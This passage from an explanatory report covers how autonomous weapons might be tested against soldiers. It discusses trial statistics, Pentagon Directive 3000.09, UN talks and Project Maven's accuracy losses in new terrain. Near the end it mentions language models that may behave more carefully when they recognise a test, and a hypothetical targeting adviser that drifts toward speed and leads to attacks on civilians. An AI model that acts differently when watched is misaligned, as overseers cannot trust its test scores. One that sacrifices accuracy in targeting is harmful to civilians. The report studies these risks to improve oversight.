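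Copies of a weapon raise a related problem because they share one program. Suppose 1,000 human crews each meet a school bus of an unfamiliar design, and each crew has a 1 percent chance of attacking it. On average there will be ten wrongful attacks, and probably between 4 and 16. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a weapon meet the same kind of bus, and there is a 1 percent chance that their program misclassifies it as an armoured vehicle. The average is again ten, but there is a 99 percent chance that no weapon attacks and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do.

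The weapon is as good as the crews by the definition of parity. Many people would still consider it more dangerous, and a test without the new bus would not reveal the danger. Soldiers share orders, training and rumours, so their errors are not fully independent either, but two crews differ far more than two copies of a program.

Buying weapons from several companies may not solve this problem, because the weapons may fail in the same situations. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment on ordinary software in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written separately by different people, on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. If one company's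 weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, a competitor's may well do the same, especially if both companies trained their weapons on similar images.

Software updates are a further problem because the clean trials tested the old program. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In data from one command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew slightly less than fourfold. A weapon that kept learning after delivery would be even harder to assess, and IDA lists such learning as one reason normal testing cannot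 cover every decision an autonomous system might face.

### Getting more from each trial

Testers can save trials by showing the same recorded scenes to soldiers and to the machine. Scenes that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements matter. If b is the share of scenes that only the soldiers get wrong, and c the share that only the machine gets wrong, the number of scenes needed is approximately

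n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

Suppose again that soldiers err on 2 percent of scenes and the machine on 1 percent, and that both err on the same 0.8 percent. Then b is 1.2 percent, c is 0.2 percent, and about 860 scenes are enough, compared with about 1,800 for each side in separate trials. The saving depends on how much the errors overlap. If the soldiers' errors were independent of the machine's, the paired design would also need about 1,800 scenes.

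Soldiers judging recorded scenes on a screen are not exhausted or afraid of being shot. Arkin and Heller expect machines to do better largely because soldiers in combat are both, so recorded scenes could make soldiers look better than they are in combat. They could also make soldiers look worse, because soldiers watching a recording can't shout a warning or move closer for a better view. Running a machine silently beside human crews would avoid some of these problems.

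Testers can also get by with fewer trials if they test hard cases more often than they occur. When errors are very rare, a random sample is almost all easy cases, and *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) shows that the number of random trials needed for a given relative precision grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Suppose that 2 percent of the civilian vehicles a weapon meets are hard cases, such as tractors carrying long pipes at dusk. The weapon attacks 20 percent of these but only one in 10,000 of the others, so its overall error rate is 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.0001, or about 0.41 percent. A random sample of 1,000 vehicles would include only about 20 hard cases. If testers instead ran 500 hard and 500 ordinary cases and weighted the results by 2 and 98 percent, their estimate would be as precise as one from nearly 13,000 random trials.

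*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends weighting an organisation's existing test cases in the same way, since labelled data take so long to collect. But the estimate is accurate only if the weights are. If hard cases made up 6 percent of the vehicles in the war zone, the true error rate would be about 1.2 percent, three times the estimate, and testers can't assign a weight to a kind of case that nobody has thought of. Accelerated tests of this kind can also give results that do not repeat. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) gives an example, comparing pairs of independent runs of one such test for driverless cars.

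Simulation makes very large numbers of trials practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that fast computers had made very long tests feasible. They thought that confidence then depended on other things, such as whether the simulated set-up and the answer key can be trusted. If there is a 10 percent chance that a simulator misrepresents how a bus looks through a thermal camera, a million runs without an error can hardly make anyone more than about 90 percent sure that the weapon will spare real buses.

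### Starting from what testers already believe

Testers usually have some evidence before trials begin, which may include design reviews, simulations and the record of an earlier model. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the results of new trials. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible error rate, which together form the prior, and then updates these probabilities with the trial results. When errors are rare, however, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor had little basis for choosing.

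Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger by asking for less. In the version set out by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor needs to state only a design goal g, the confidence θ that the system already meets it, and the lowest error rate that is physically plausible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. After n clean trials, the confidence that the error rate is no higher than p, where p is above g, is at least

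θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The least favourable prior puts all the good systems exactly at the goal and all the bad ones just above p, because those are the hardest to tell apart using error-free trials.

Suppose a ministry wants to be 95 percent confident that a weapon's error rate is at most 0.1 percent, and the design goal was 0.01 percent. If assessors were already 90 percent confident that the weapon met the goal, they need 830 error-free trials, far fewer than the 2,995 in the first table. If they were 50 percent confident, they need 3,270, and if they were 10 percent confident, 5,710. (Here, 95 percent is the probability that the weapon is good enough, while in the first table it is the chance that a bad weapon would fail the test.) For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread, from 69 million miles with 90 percent prior confidence to 476 million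 with 10 percent. RAND's figure of 275 million falls between the two.

Under this method, a single error raises the number of trials required in the 90 percent case from 830 to about 7,700, if assessors assume that no weapon can have an error rate below one in a million. The least favourable prior is then one in which weapons that meet the goal almost never err, so an error is strong evidence that this weapon doesn't meet it.

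The method can also be used to calculate how many more trials an update requires. Suppose the old version has passed its 830 clean trials. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no more trials. If they are 99 percent confident, they need about 240, and if they are 80 percent confident, about 2,200, more than the original test required.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed that when assessors doubt that trials are independent, their confidence rises with the first failure-free trials but eventually falls again, because a very long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when tests may be correlated, a record with some failures can eventually support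 near-certainty. Salako and Muhammad also showed that a log can make a system look much safer than the full details would justify if it doesn't record whether each failure was a false alarm, such as a weapon attacking a bus, or a miss, such as a weapon ignoring a tank.

The reduction from 2,995 trials to 830 depends entirely on the assessors' prior confidence of 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a developer's record can justify. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n similar projects all succeed, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight successes in a row. A developer relying on its record alone would therefore need eight earlier weapons, similar to the new one, each already shown to have an error rate of 0.01 percent or less.

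## The tests and approvals that exist before a weapon is fielded

The US Department of Defense's published rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but it specifies no error rates or numbers of trials and does not use soldiers' performance as a standard. A weapon can therefore pass every step of the procedure without anyone finding out whether it chooses targets as well as soldiers do.

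### What testers have to do

The directive requires verification and validation of each weapon's hardware and software, and two kinds of trial. Engineers run developmental tests while they can still change the design. In operational tests, the kind of troops who will use the weapon try it in conditions as close to war as the testers can manage. For example, a drone built to hunt armoured vehicles might first fly over a range where engineers have parked tanks and buses. Later, an ordinary unit might use it at night against a mock enemy that jams the drone's radio and hides tanks under nets.

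Together these tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. This is difficult because decoys and camouflage can defeat a weapon that did well on the range, and a mock enemy can try only the tricks that the testers have thought of. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions from an operator. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour and check that the weapon can withstand hacking. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them, but not to mines or cyberweapons.

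Testing is supposed to continue after a weapon enters service. Whenever engineers change the software, they must check that its critical safety features still work, using simulation and other automated tools where they can. They must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. Quick changes are valuable in a war, but a new version may need thousands of error-free trials, and an army that updates its drones every few weeks can hardly run that many on a range each time. Checking the safety features is much quicker, but it doesn't measure how often the new version would attack a bus.

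The armed services test their own weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, oversees standards for realistic testing and decides what data the services must collect after fielding. The director's office also approves operational test plans and judges whether testing was rigorous enough, but only for major programmes and any others that the Pentagon places under the office's oversight. A cheap drone may fall into neither category.

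In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff. Comparing machines with soldiers would add to the office's work, because someone would have to design and stage hundreds or thousands of encounters and record what each target really was.

### Two approvals by senior officials

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, first before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when the Pentagon stops exploring a technology and starts engineering a product. Fielding makes the weapon available for real operations.

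| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability in those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
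| Risk of mistakes | The design and planned use take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safety features are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests assessed the weapon's reliability, but the directive sets no required level of reliability. The officials can still refuse a weapon because of its test results. The under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees work on minimum thresholds for reliability, takes part only in the earlier approval, when there are no final results to compare with a threshold. The operational test director has no approval authority at either stage, only a representative on the working group that advises the officials.

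A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved weapon, putting it outside the original approval. This should stop a force from getting approval for a drone that hunts tanks in the desert and then adapting it to hunt trucks in a city without getting approval again. But the directive doesn't define "substantially". Engineers could retrain the drone's software on a few thousand new pictures, consider the change minor, and unknowingly alter how it responds to buses. The rule also applies only to modified weapons, so if the enemy changes tactics and the weapon stays the same, it is up to the services to notice that they need to test it again.

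The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if nobody intends them to work in an autonomous mode, even if their software allows it. A drone like the Altius, which can fly a whole attack by itself, could therefore be exempt if an operator always selects the target. Also exempt are weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels and vehicles, or drones by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles, if an operator supervises them and can stop them. The last exemption covers weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

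The exemption for defensive weapons is reasonable, since an operator may not have time to approve every shot at a volley of missiles. But it covers some dangerous situations, like the one in which the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner because they thought they were defending their ship. Exempt weapons must still go through the ordinary tests and a legal review, and the Pentagon must document why each one is exempt.

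In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior approval for other weapons. The department must still test the weapon and review its legality, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that it has done so. The directive sets no time limit on waivers. Armed forces are most likely to ask for a waiver during a war, when they have the least time for testing.

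Outsiders can't tell how much difference the senior review makes. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed one, and it has said nothing about reviews since. Congress may learn more, because a US Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons that include reporting provisions (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A list of approvals and waivers would show how often the Pentagon uses the procedure. The reports would be evidence of parity only if they also included test results for the weapons and for soldiers doing the same tasks.

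### How much confidence is sufficient

"Sufficient confidence" could mean very different amounts of testing. An official who accepted 299 error-free encounters with buses and one who insisted on 2,995 could both be following the directive. The directive sets no minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives an under secretary the job of overseeing the work of setting them, so somebody was evidently expected to do it.

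The Pentagon has good reason not to use one numerical standard for every weapon. The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of a mistake, and a weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean endangers far fewer civilians than a drone over a city. But the Pentagon could set and publish a number for each weapon. Without it, outsiders can't judge how hard a test the weapon passed.

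The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so a weapon can't meet the standard by never firing. The drafters didn't use soldiers' error rate as the benchmark for what is acceptable, though it would be an obvious choice. The directive often uses the phrase "human judgment" to mean the judgment that commanders and operators must be able to exercise over the use of force, not how accurately people choose targets.

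Even a full count of unintended engagements would leave out some wrongful attacks. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. When coalition aircraft bombed Basim Razzo's home in Mosul, the commanders thought it was part of a car-bomb factory and intended to hit it, so on a literal reading the engagement was intended. If a commander had sent an autonomous weapon to find car-bomb factories and it had chosen the same house, the engagement would have been unintended. Testers who applied this definition to both cases would count only the machine's mistake. The definition suits the directive's purpose of keeping weapons under their commanders' control, but a comparison with soldiers needs to count both mistakes.

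In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that summarises a *Washington Post* article. An update could add the missing thresholds or weaken the testing requirements. Weaker requirements are a real possibility, because US diplomats removed similar safeguards from an international text that September.

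### What a legal reviewer needs from testers

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol separately requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policies require legal reviews, including the two in the table above.

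With most weapons, the user chooses the target, so the reviewer doesn't have to assess that choice. A lawyer reviewing a new rifle bullet mainly considers the wounds it causes, because the soldier who fires it is responsible for aiming at the right person. An autonomous weapon selects the target itself, so whether it can be lawful depends partly on how it behaves, which the reviewer has to learn from testers.

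Suppose a lawyer is reviewing Trumbull's imaginary drone, which recognises armoured vehicles well but sometimes mistakes school buses for them. The lawyer would need to know how often it makes that mistake, at what distance and in what light, and whether anyone has tested it on ambulances and tractors. The lawyer would also need to know how far and how long the drone can search, what it does if it loses contact with its operator, and which version of the software the testers used. If testers reported only how well it recognises armoured vehicles, the lawyer would have no reason to keep the drone away from schools.

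A careful review could therefore collect much of the evidence needed to compare a weapon with soldiers. It would probably not collect the soldiers' error rate, because Article 36 requires a state to determine whether the law prohibits the weapon, not whether soldiers would do better. Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 doesn't require it to publish the results.

### The Geneva talks

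International rules could make states test their weapons to a common standard. Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In December 2025 the convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) had a draft, its *Rolling text* (2025). Under this draft, states should conduct legal reviews and run tests on weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

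The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was wary of tests based on simulations. The coalition also wanted to delete the word "significant" because it invited permissive interpretations. The same objection applies to "substantially" in the American directive. In both cases, the state that wants the update decides whether it is big enough to need a review.

By July 2026 the draft was more demanding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described and defended it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft would require states to test weapons in realistic and variable operational environments, and to ensure that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, though "adequately" is no more precise than "sufficient".

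The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects can stop being military targets before a strike, and the ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but is back to only civilian use when the weapon strikes. These restrictions would roughly limit autonomous weapons to the targets for which testers can measure parity with soldiers.

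On the last day of the final meeting, Tan reports, US and Russian diplomats had the requirement for predictable and reliable operation deleted. They also removed a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) leads with that cut. A transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the chair admitting earlier that some delegations did not accept certain terms in the draft as agreed terms in the law of war. The chair tried to save the disputed paragraph by explaining what the terms meant in this context, and Switzerland warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. The US and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to the closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

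The complaint about undefined terms has some merit, but negotiators could have addressed it by requiring states to give a weapon's error rate for each approved task and set of conditions. Deleting the requirement instead left states with less to prove. The chair later told a United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

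The convention's review conference took up the subject in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. On 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks from a treaty supporter's viewpoint. At about two in the morning, the draft decision was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The instrument's legal status remains open, and any member state can block it. In the meantime, each state decides for itself how much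 testing its weapons need.

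## When conditions in the field differ from the test

However much testing a state does, the results apply only to conditions like those of the tests. A weapon that made no errors in 2,995 encounters on a dry summer range could make many in snow. Engineers call it distribution shift when a system operates in conditions different from those in which it was trained or tested. Soldiers who move from a desert to a jungle face this problem too, but they can notice the change and take more care, whereas a standard image classifier gives an answer for any picture, even one unlike those it was trained on.

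### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort things into categories. To build one that recognises tanks, engineers show it thousands of pictures labelled "tank" or "bus". For each picture, the program computes a score for each label, and a training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to raise the correct label's score. After many rounds, the program labels nearly all the training pictures correctly. Engineers never give it a definition of a tank, so it relies on whatever differences separated the two groups of pictures.

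Suppose engineers train a classifier to tell tanks from buses, using photographs in which all the tanks are on a sandy range and all the buses are on city streets. The classifier could separate the two groups by the shape of the vehicle or by the colour of the ground, which may be easier to learn. Engineers usually test a classifier on pictures set aside from the same collection. One that relies on ground colour will pass, because the tanks in those pictures are on sand too. In the field, it may miss a tank on a snowy road and mistake a school bus on a dirt track for a tank.

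A classifier that relied on the vehicle's shape would have got the same score, so the score can't show whether the engineers' classifier relies on shape or on something else. A good test result therefore doesn't guarantee good performance outside the tested conditions. More trials under the same conditions don't help, because the formulas for estimating an error rate from trials without errors assume that the trials are a random sample of what the weapon will meet in war.

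*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on object detection, tries to separate the ways conditions can differ. Fog, poor light or a new sensor changes how objects look. The mix of objects changes when an army moves from a front line full of tanks to a town with hardly any. In new surroundings, familiar objects can appear smaller, closer together or against a different background. Local habits may also matter. If trucks with men standing in the back nearly always belonged to militias in the training pictures, a classifier might mislabel farm workers in a region where people travel to the fields that way.

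Engineers can make the problem worse by testing repeatedly in one place. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) imagine a weapon trained on images of many kinds of terrain but tested only in temperate Europe. As engineers tune it to do better in those tests, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images.

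A change in the mix of conditions can also reverse a comparison with soldiers. Suppose a machine wrongly attacks a bus in 1 percent of encounters in summer and 10 percent in snow, while soldiers do so in 3 percent and 5 percent. If a tenth of the trial encounters take place in snow, the machine's overall error rate is 1.9 percent and the soldiers' is 3.2 percent. In a winter war where six encounters in ten take place in snow, the machine's rate is 6.4 percent and the soldiers' is 4.2 percent. The machine would then kill more people by mistake than the soldiers it replaced, even though it had matched them in a fair test.

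### Measured losses in aerial images

Research on detecting vehicles in overhead images gives some idea of how large these effects are. Most of these studies measure performance by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a program finds more of the objects and falls when it raises more false alarms.

In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues, from two universities and the US Army Research Laboratory, took detectors trained on overhead pictures of one region and gave them artificial training pictures that resembled another. The real pictures came from New Zealand, Utah and an existing public collection. Each pixel covered 12.5 centimetres of ground in all three sets, so resolution doesn't explain the differences between them. Average precision in the new region rose by 4 to 23 percent. That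 gain is a rough measure of how much precision the detectors had lost because they weren't trained on pictures of the region. It is probably an underestimate, since real local pictures would have helped more.

Much the same group then looked for the kinds of scene in which detectors do worst. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, generated 5,453 pictures covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather, and ran three types of detector on them. The detectors repeatedly did poorly on urban and industrial scenes, whichever real pictures they had been trained on. Average precision rose by up to 13 percent when the group added about 2,000 real pictures of a kind of scene that detectors handled poorly to training sets many times that size.

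In unfamiliar conditions, detectors do worst on small objects. *LiG-DETR* (2026) tested a new detector on drone pictures from five conditions absent from its training: sun, dusk, fog, night and rain. It scored 57.1 on large objects but only 16.5 on small ones, which show few details. People seen from a high-flying drone are small objects. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey, reports that two well-known detectors scored 30 and 50 percent lower on aerial pictures than on pictures taken from the ground. Both detectors are old, though, and some of the drop must come from aerial pictures being harder for any detector, including one trained on them.

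More flexible detectors have the same problem. Users can ask an "open-vocabulary" detector for any object by name, without training it on that object first. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) found that, on a measure combining precision and recall, the best one scored 0.53 out of 1 on a clean set of aerial pictures. Scores were lower on crowded satellite pictures in which many objects were less than 20 pixels across.

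Standard tests leave out some conditions. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), several leading video collections for testing programs that spot drones from the ground contain only clear weather, including the footage shot at night. A top score on one of these collections therefore doesn't show how well a program spots drones in fog.

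All these results concern machines. Trained analysts also find small vehicles in fog hard to recognise, so researchers would have to show the same pictures to machines and analysts to compare their performance.

### Maven in the desert, the jungle and the snow

The best-known military figures come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. People decide what to attack, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon, but its image-recognition programs do a job that such a weapon would have to do alone.

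The Kyiv Independent article *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) reports Bloomberg's comparison of Maven with soldiers. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has since published a book about Maven, gave further figures in an interview with The Wire China. Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and *Point, click, destroy*, both reviews of Manson's book, cover the early deployments.

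| Conditions | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, first deployment | Fewer than half of detections correct | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, start of the 2022 invasion | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, various kinds of image, reported in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers | York |
| The same, in snow | 30% | York |

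Manson's explanation resembles the example of the tanks on sand. The programs had learned from desert video, but in the Philippines the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, the programs failed to recognise things in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off.

The figures may not all measure the same thing. The one for Somalia is precision, the share of detections that were right, while the others could be precision or the share of objects found. The gap between 30 percent in snow and 84 percent for soldiers is also misleading, because snow hides tanks from people too, and York gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow. Manson says the Maven team struggled to decide whether its algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline. It would help to know how the 84 percent figure was obtained,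 and on which pictures.

The Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian columns on the road to Kyiv, companies used them to retrain the programs, and scores began to recover. By May 2022, about three months into the invasion, the US Army was regularly passing the Ukrainians possible targets found with Maven's help, according to Kraus. During those first months, people could discard Maven's bad detections, but nobody could have done that for an autonomous weapon running the same programs.

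Maven has since grown, and by September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using its main platform (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes dramatic improvement since exercises in 2023 and 2024 but gives no accuracy figure. Manson told The Wire China that a large effort to recognise Chinese warships had some success, though accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's vision models, says the agency is working to match or exceed human accuracy. The old figures are a poor guide to what Maven can do today, but they show how far a system's accuracy can fall when it moves to a new country.

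### Cases that nobody has tested

Even within one region, a weapon will meet things that never came up in testing. Testers can estimate how often with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of trials

Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and sort the objects into types, such as "hay wagon" or "bus with a roof rack". If 40 types come up exactly once, the chance that the next object is of a type they have never seen is about 40/1,000, or 4 percent. This is because any of the 1,000 trials could just as easily have come last, and its object would then have been of a new type only if that type appeared in no other trial, which is true of 40 trials.

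Differences between the test and the field matter most when engineers use trials to find and fix mistakes. Suppose they fix the weapon until it correctly handles every type of object that came up in 1,000 trials. It will then get a perfect score on those same cases. But if about 4 percent of the objects it encounters in the field are of unfamiliar types, and it wrongly attacks a quarter of those, its error rate in the field will be about 1 percent (0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01). Engineers would need new trials to detect these errors.

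The estimate also depends on how finely testers divide the types. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines drones that kill several civilians because their software misreads a pattern on local traditional clothing. Testers had checked the software on clothing from the region, but the mistake occurs only when the drone sees the pattern from a particular angle. Testers who recorded "traditional clothing" as a single type would have counted the clothing as thoroughly familiar.

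The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the weapon will meet. A count of rare vehicles in Nevada is weak evidence of how many surprises there will be in Ukraine, so the 4 percent is likely to be too low for a war somewhere the weapon hasn't been tested.

### What simulation can and can't add

Simulation lets testers try conditions that would be expensive or dangerous to stage, such as a blizzard over a burning town. Panev and colleagues found that the kinds of scene where detectors failed on artificial pictures were mostly the ones where they failed on real pictures, which is good evidence that simulation can be useful. Their system could vary the scene, season and weather, and the number, colour and type of vehicles. But if a detector failed only when mud covered a vehicle's windows, nobody would find out unless mud happened to appear or someone thought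 to add it.

Artificial pictures can also be wrong. Several of the image generators that Panev and colleagues tried drew aerial scenes with impossible perspectives or objects of inconsistent size, and people had to check the labels by hand. A simulator for weapons would need to reproduce thermal cameras, smoke and damaged vehicles. The only way to check that it does so correctly is to compare it with real data from similar conditions, and such data may not exist for a war that hasn't started.

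Simulating the people who use a system is even harder. CSIS reports that Maven's platform now includes large language models, and a former Maven official told Manson that these can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Kwik imagines a language model that advises officers on targets and does well in tests. In this scenario, hurried officers in combat write urgent-sounding questions, the model starts favouring speed over accuracy, and the officers approve attacks on civilians. Testers could have tried to imitate the stress, but Kwik points out that people who know they are in a simulation may write differently.

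Language models can also sometimes recognise a test, and if a model is more careful in tests than in real use, its test score will be too high. Testers can make scenarios more realistic or run the model silently alongside officers in real operations, but they would also need to check whether its behaviour changes when they remove clues that it is being tested.

### Keeping the weapon where it works

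The simplest remedy is to approve a weapon only for conditions in which testers have tried it. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. But in close combat in a ruined street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that soldiers can use context to judge which it is, and that more data and computing power will not give a machine that judgment.

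Ramos's own example, however, is of a human error. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gunners reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers. Ramos says an AI system that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. The case supports the claim that ground combat is hard, but it doesn't show that machines would make more such mistakes than soldiers.

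American planners seem to make a similar distinction. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that officials expect to accept more risk at sea, where a weapon that misses hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, she describes the idea of treating everything in a marked area of sea as hostile once commercial ships have had time to leave.

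This is reasonable for weapons that miss, but a weapon that mistakes a ferry for a destroyer may hit the ferry, so the plan relies on the ferry having left. Identifying aircraft isn't always simple either, as the USS Vincennes case showed. Conditions also change inside the approved area. Manson reports that sea spray on the lens of a drone boat's only camera could make its software lose track of a ship.

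Narrow limits also make a weapon less useful to the military. If a weapon is approved only for clear weather, a unit under attack in fog is not allowed to use it, but the unit's commander will want to use it anyway.

### Holding fire when the input looks unfamiliar

Engineers can add a monitor, a second program that estimates whether the input resembles what the weapon has seen before and stops the weapon from firing if it doesn't. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) offers a way to test a similar approach. It simulates aerial scenes in six kinds of weather, trains six detectors, and measures how well they perform in mixed weather with and without rules that flag likely errors.

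A monitor also makes mistakes. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, and the monitor stops the weapon for 90 percent of those and, wrongly, for 5 percent of the rest. It will stop the weapon correctly 36 times and wrongly 48 times, and it will let four unfamiliar objects through. If familiar targets set off false alarms as often as other familiar objects do, the weapon will also miss 5 percent of them. A commander may ask for a less sensitive setting to avoid missing those targets, and testers would then have to measure the error rate again. An enemy could also try to look unfamiliar so that the monitor stops the weapon.

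Monitors are least useful when the software does not distinguish a new object from familiar ones. In Kwik's clothing example, the drone might classify what it detects as a familiar kind of fighter.

### Learning from mistakes after fielding

Kwik proposes that weapons still be assessed after armies start using them. Reviewers would revisit their approval as reports came in, and commanders would watch for failures during operations and respond to them. In the clothing example, several platoons in one region have similar accidents over a month. If the first platoon's report had reached the others quickly, their commanders could have grounded the drones or kept them away from villages until engineers found the cause.

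Once engineers have fixed a fault, they can correct every copy of the weapon, whereas each new rotation of soldiers has to learn the lesson again. But the fix itself takes work. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that training a single Maven algorithm takes perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled pictures. Research described in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) suggests that training on bad-weather pictures generally works better than cleaning up the pictures first. Engineers then have to check that a detector trained for fog hasn't become worse in clear skies. Like any software update, the new version may also need hundreds more clean trials.

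Kwik accepts that the first accidents may be unavoidable, so this approach can't establish parity before a weapon is fielded. It can reduce the error rate afterwards if someone finds out who died and reports it. Kwik notes that armies already have many of these practices in their doctrine but often apply them inconsistently. Deaths can stay out of the official count for more than a year, as they did after the strike on Basim Razzo's home, and drones that share a fault could repeat the same mistake many times in that period.

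## When the enemy adapts: decoys, camouflage and spoofing

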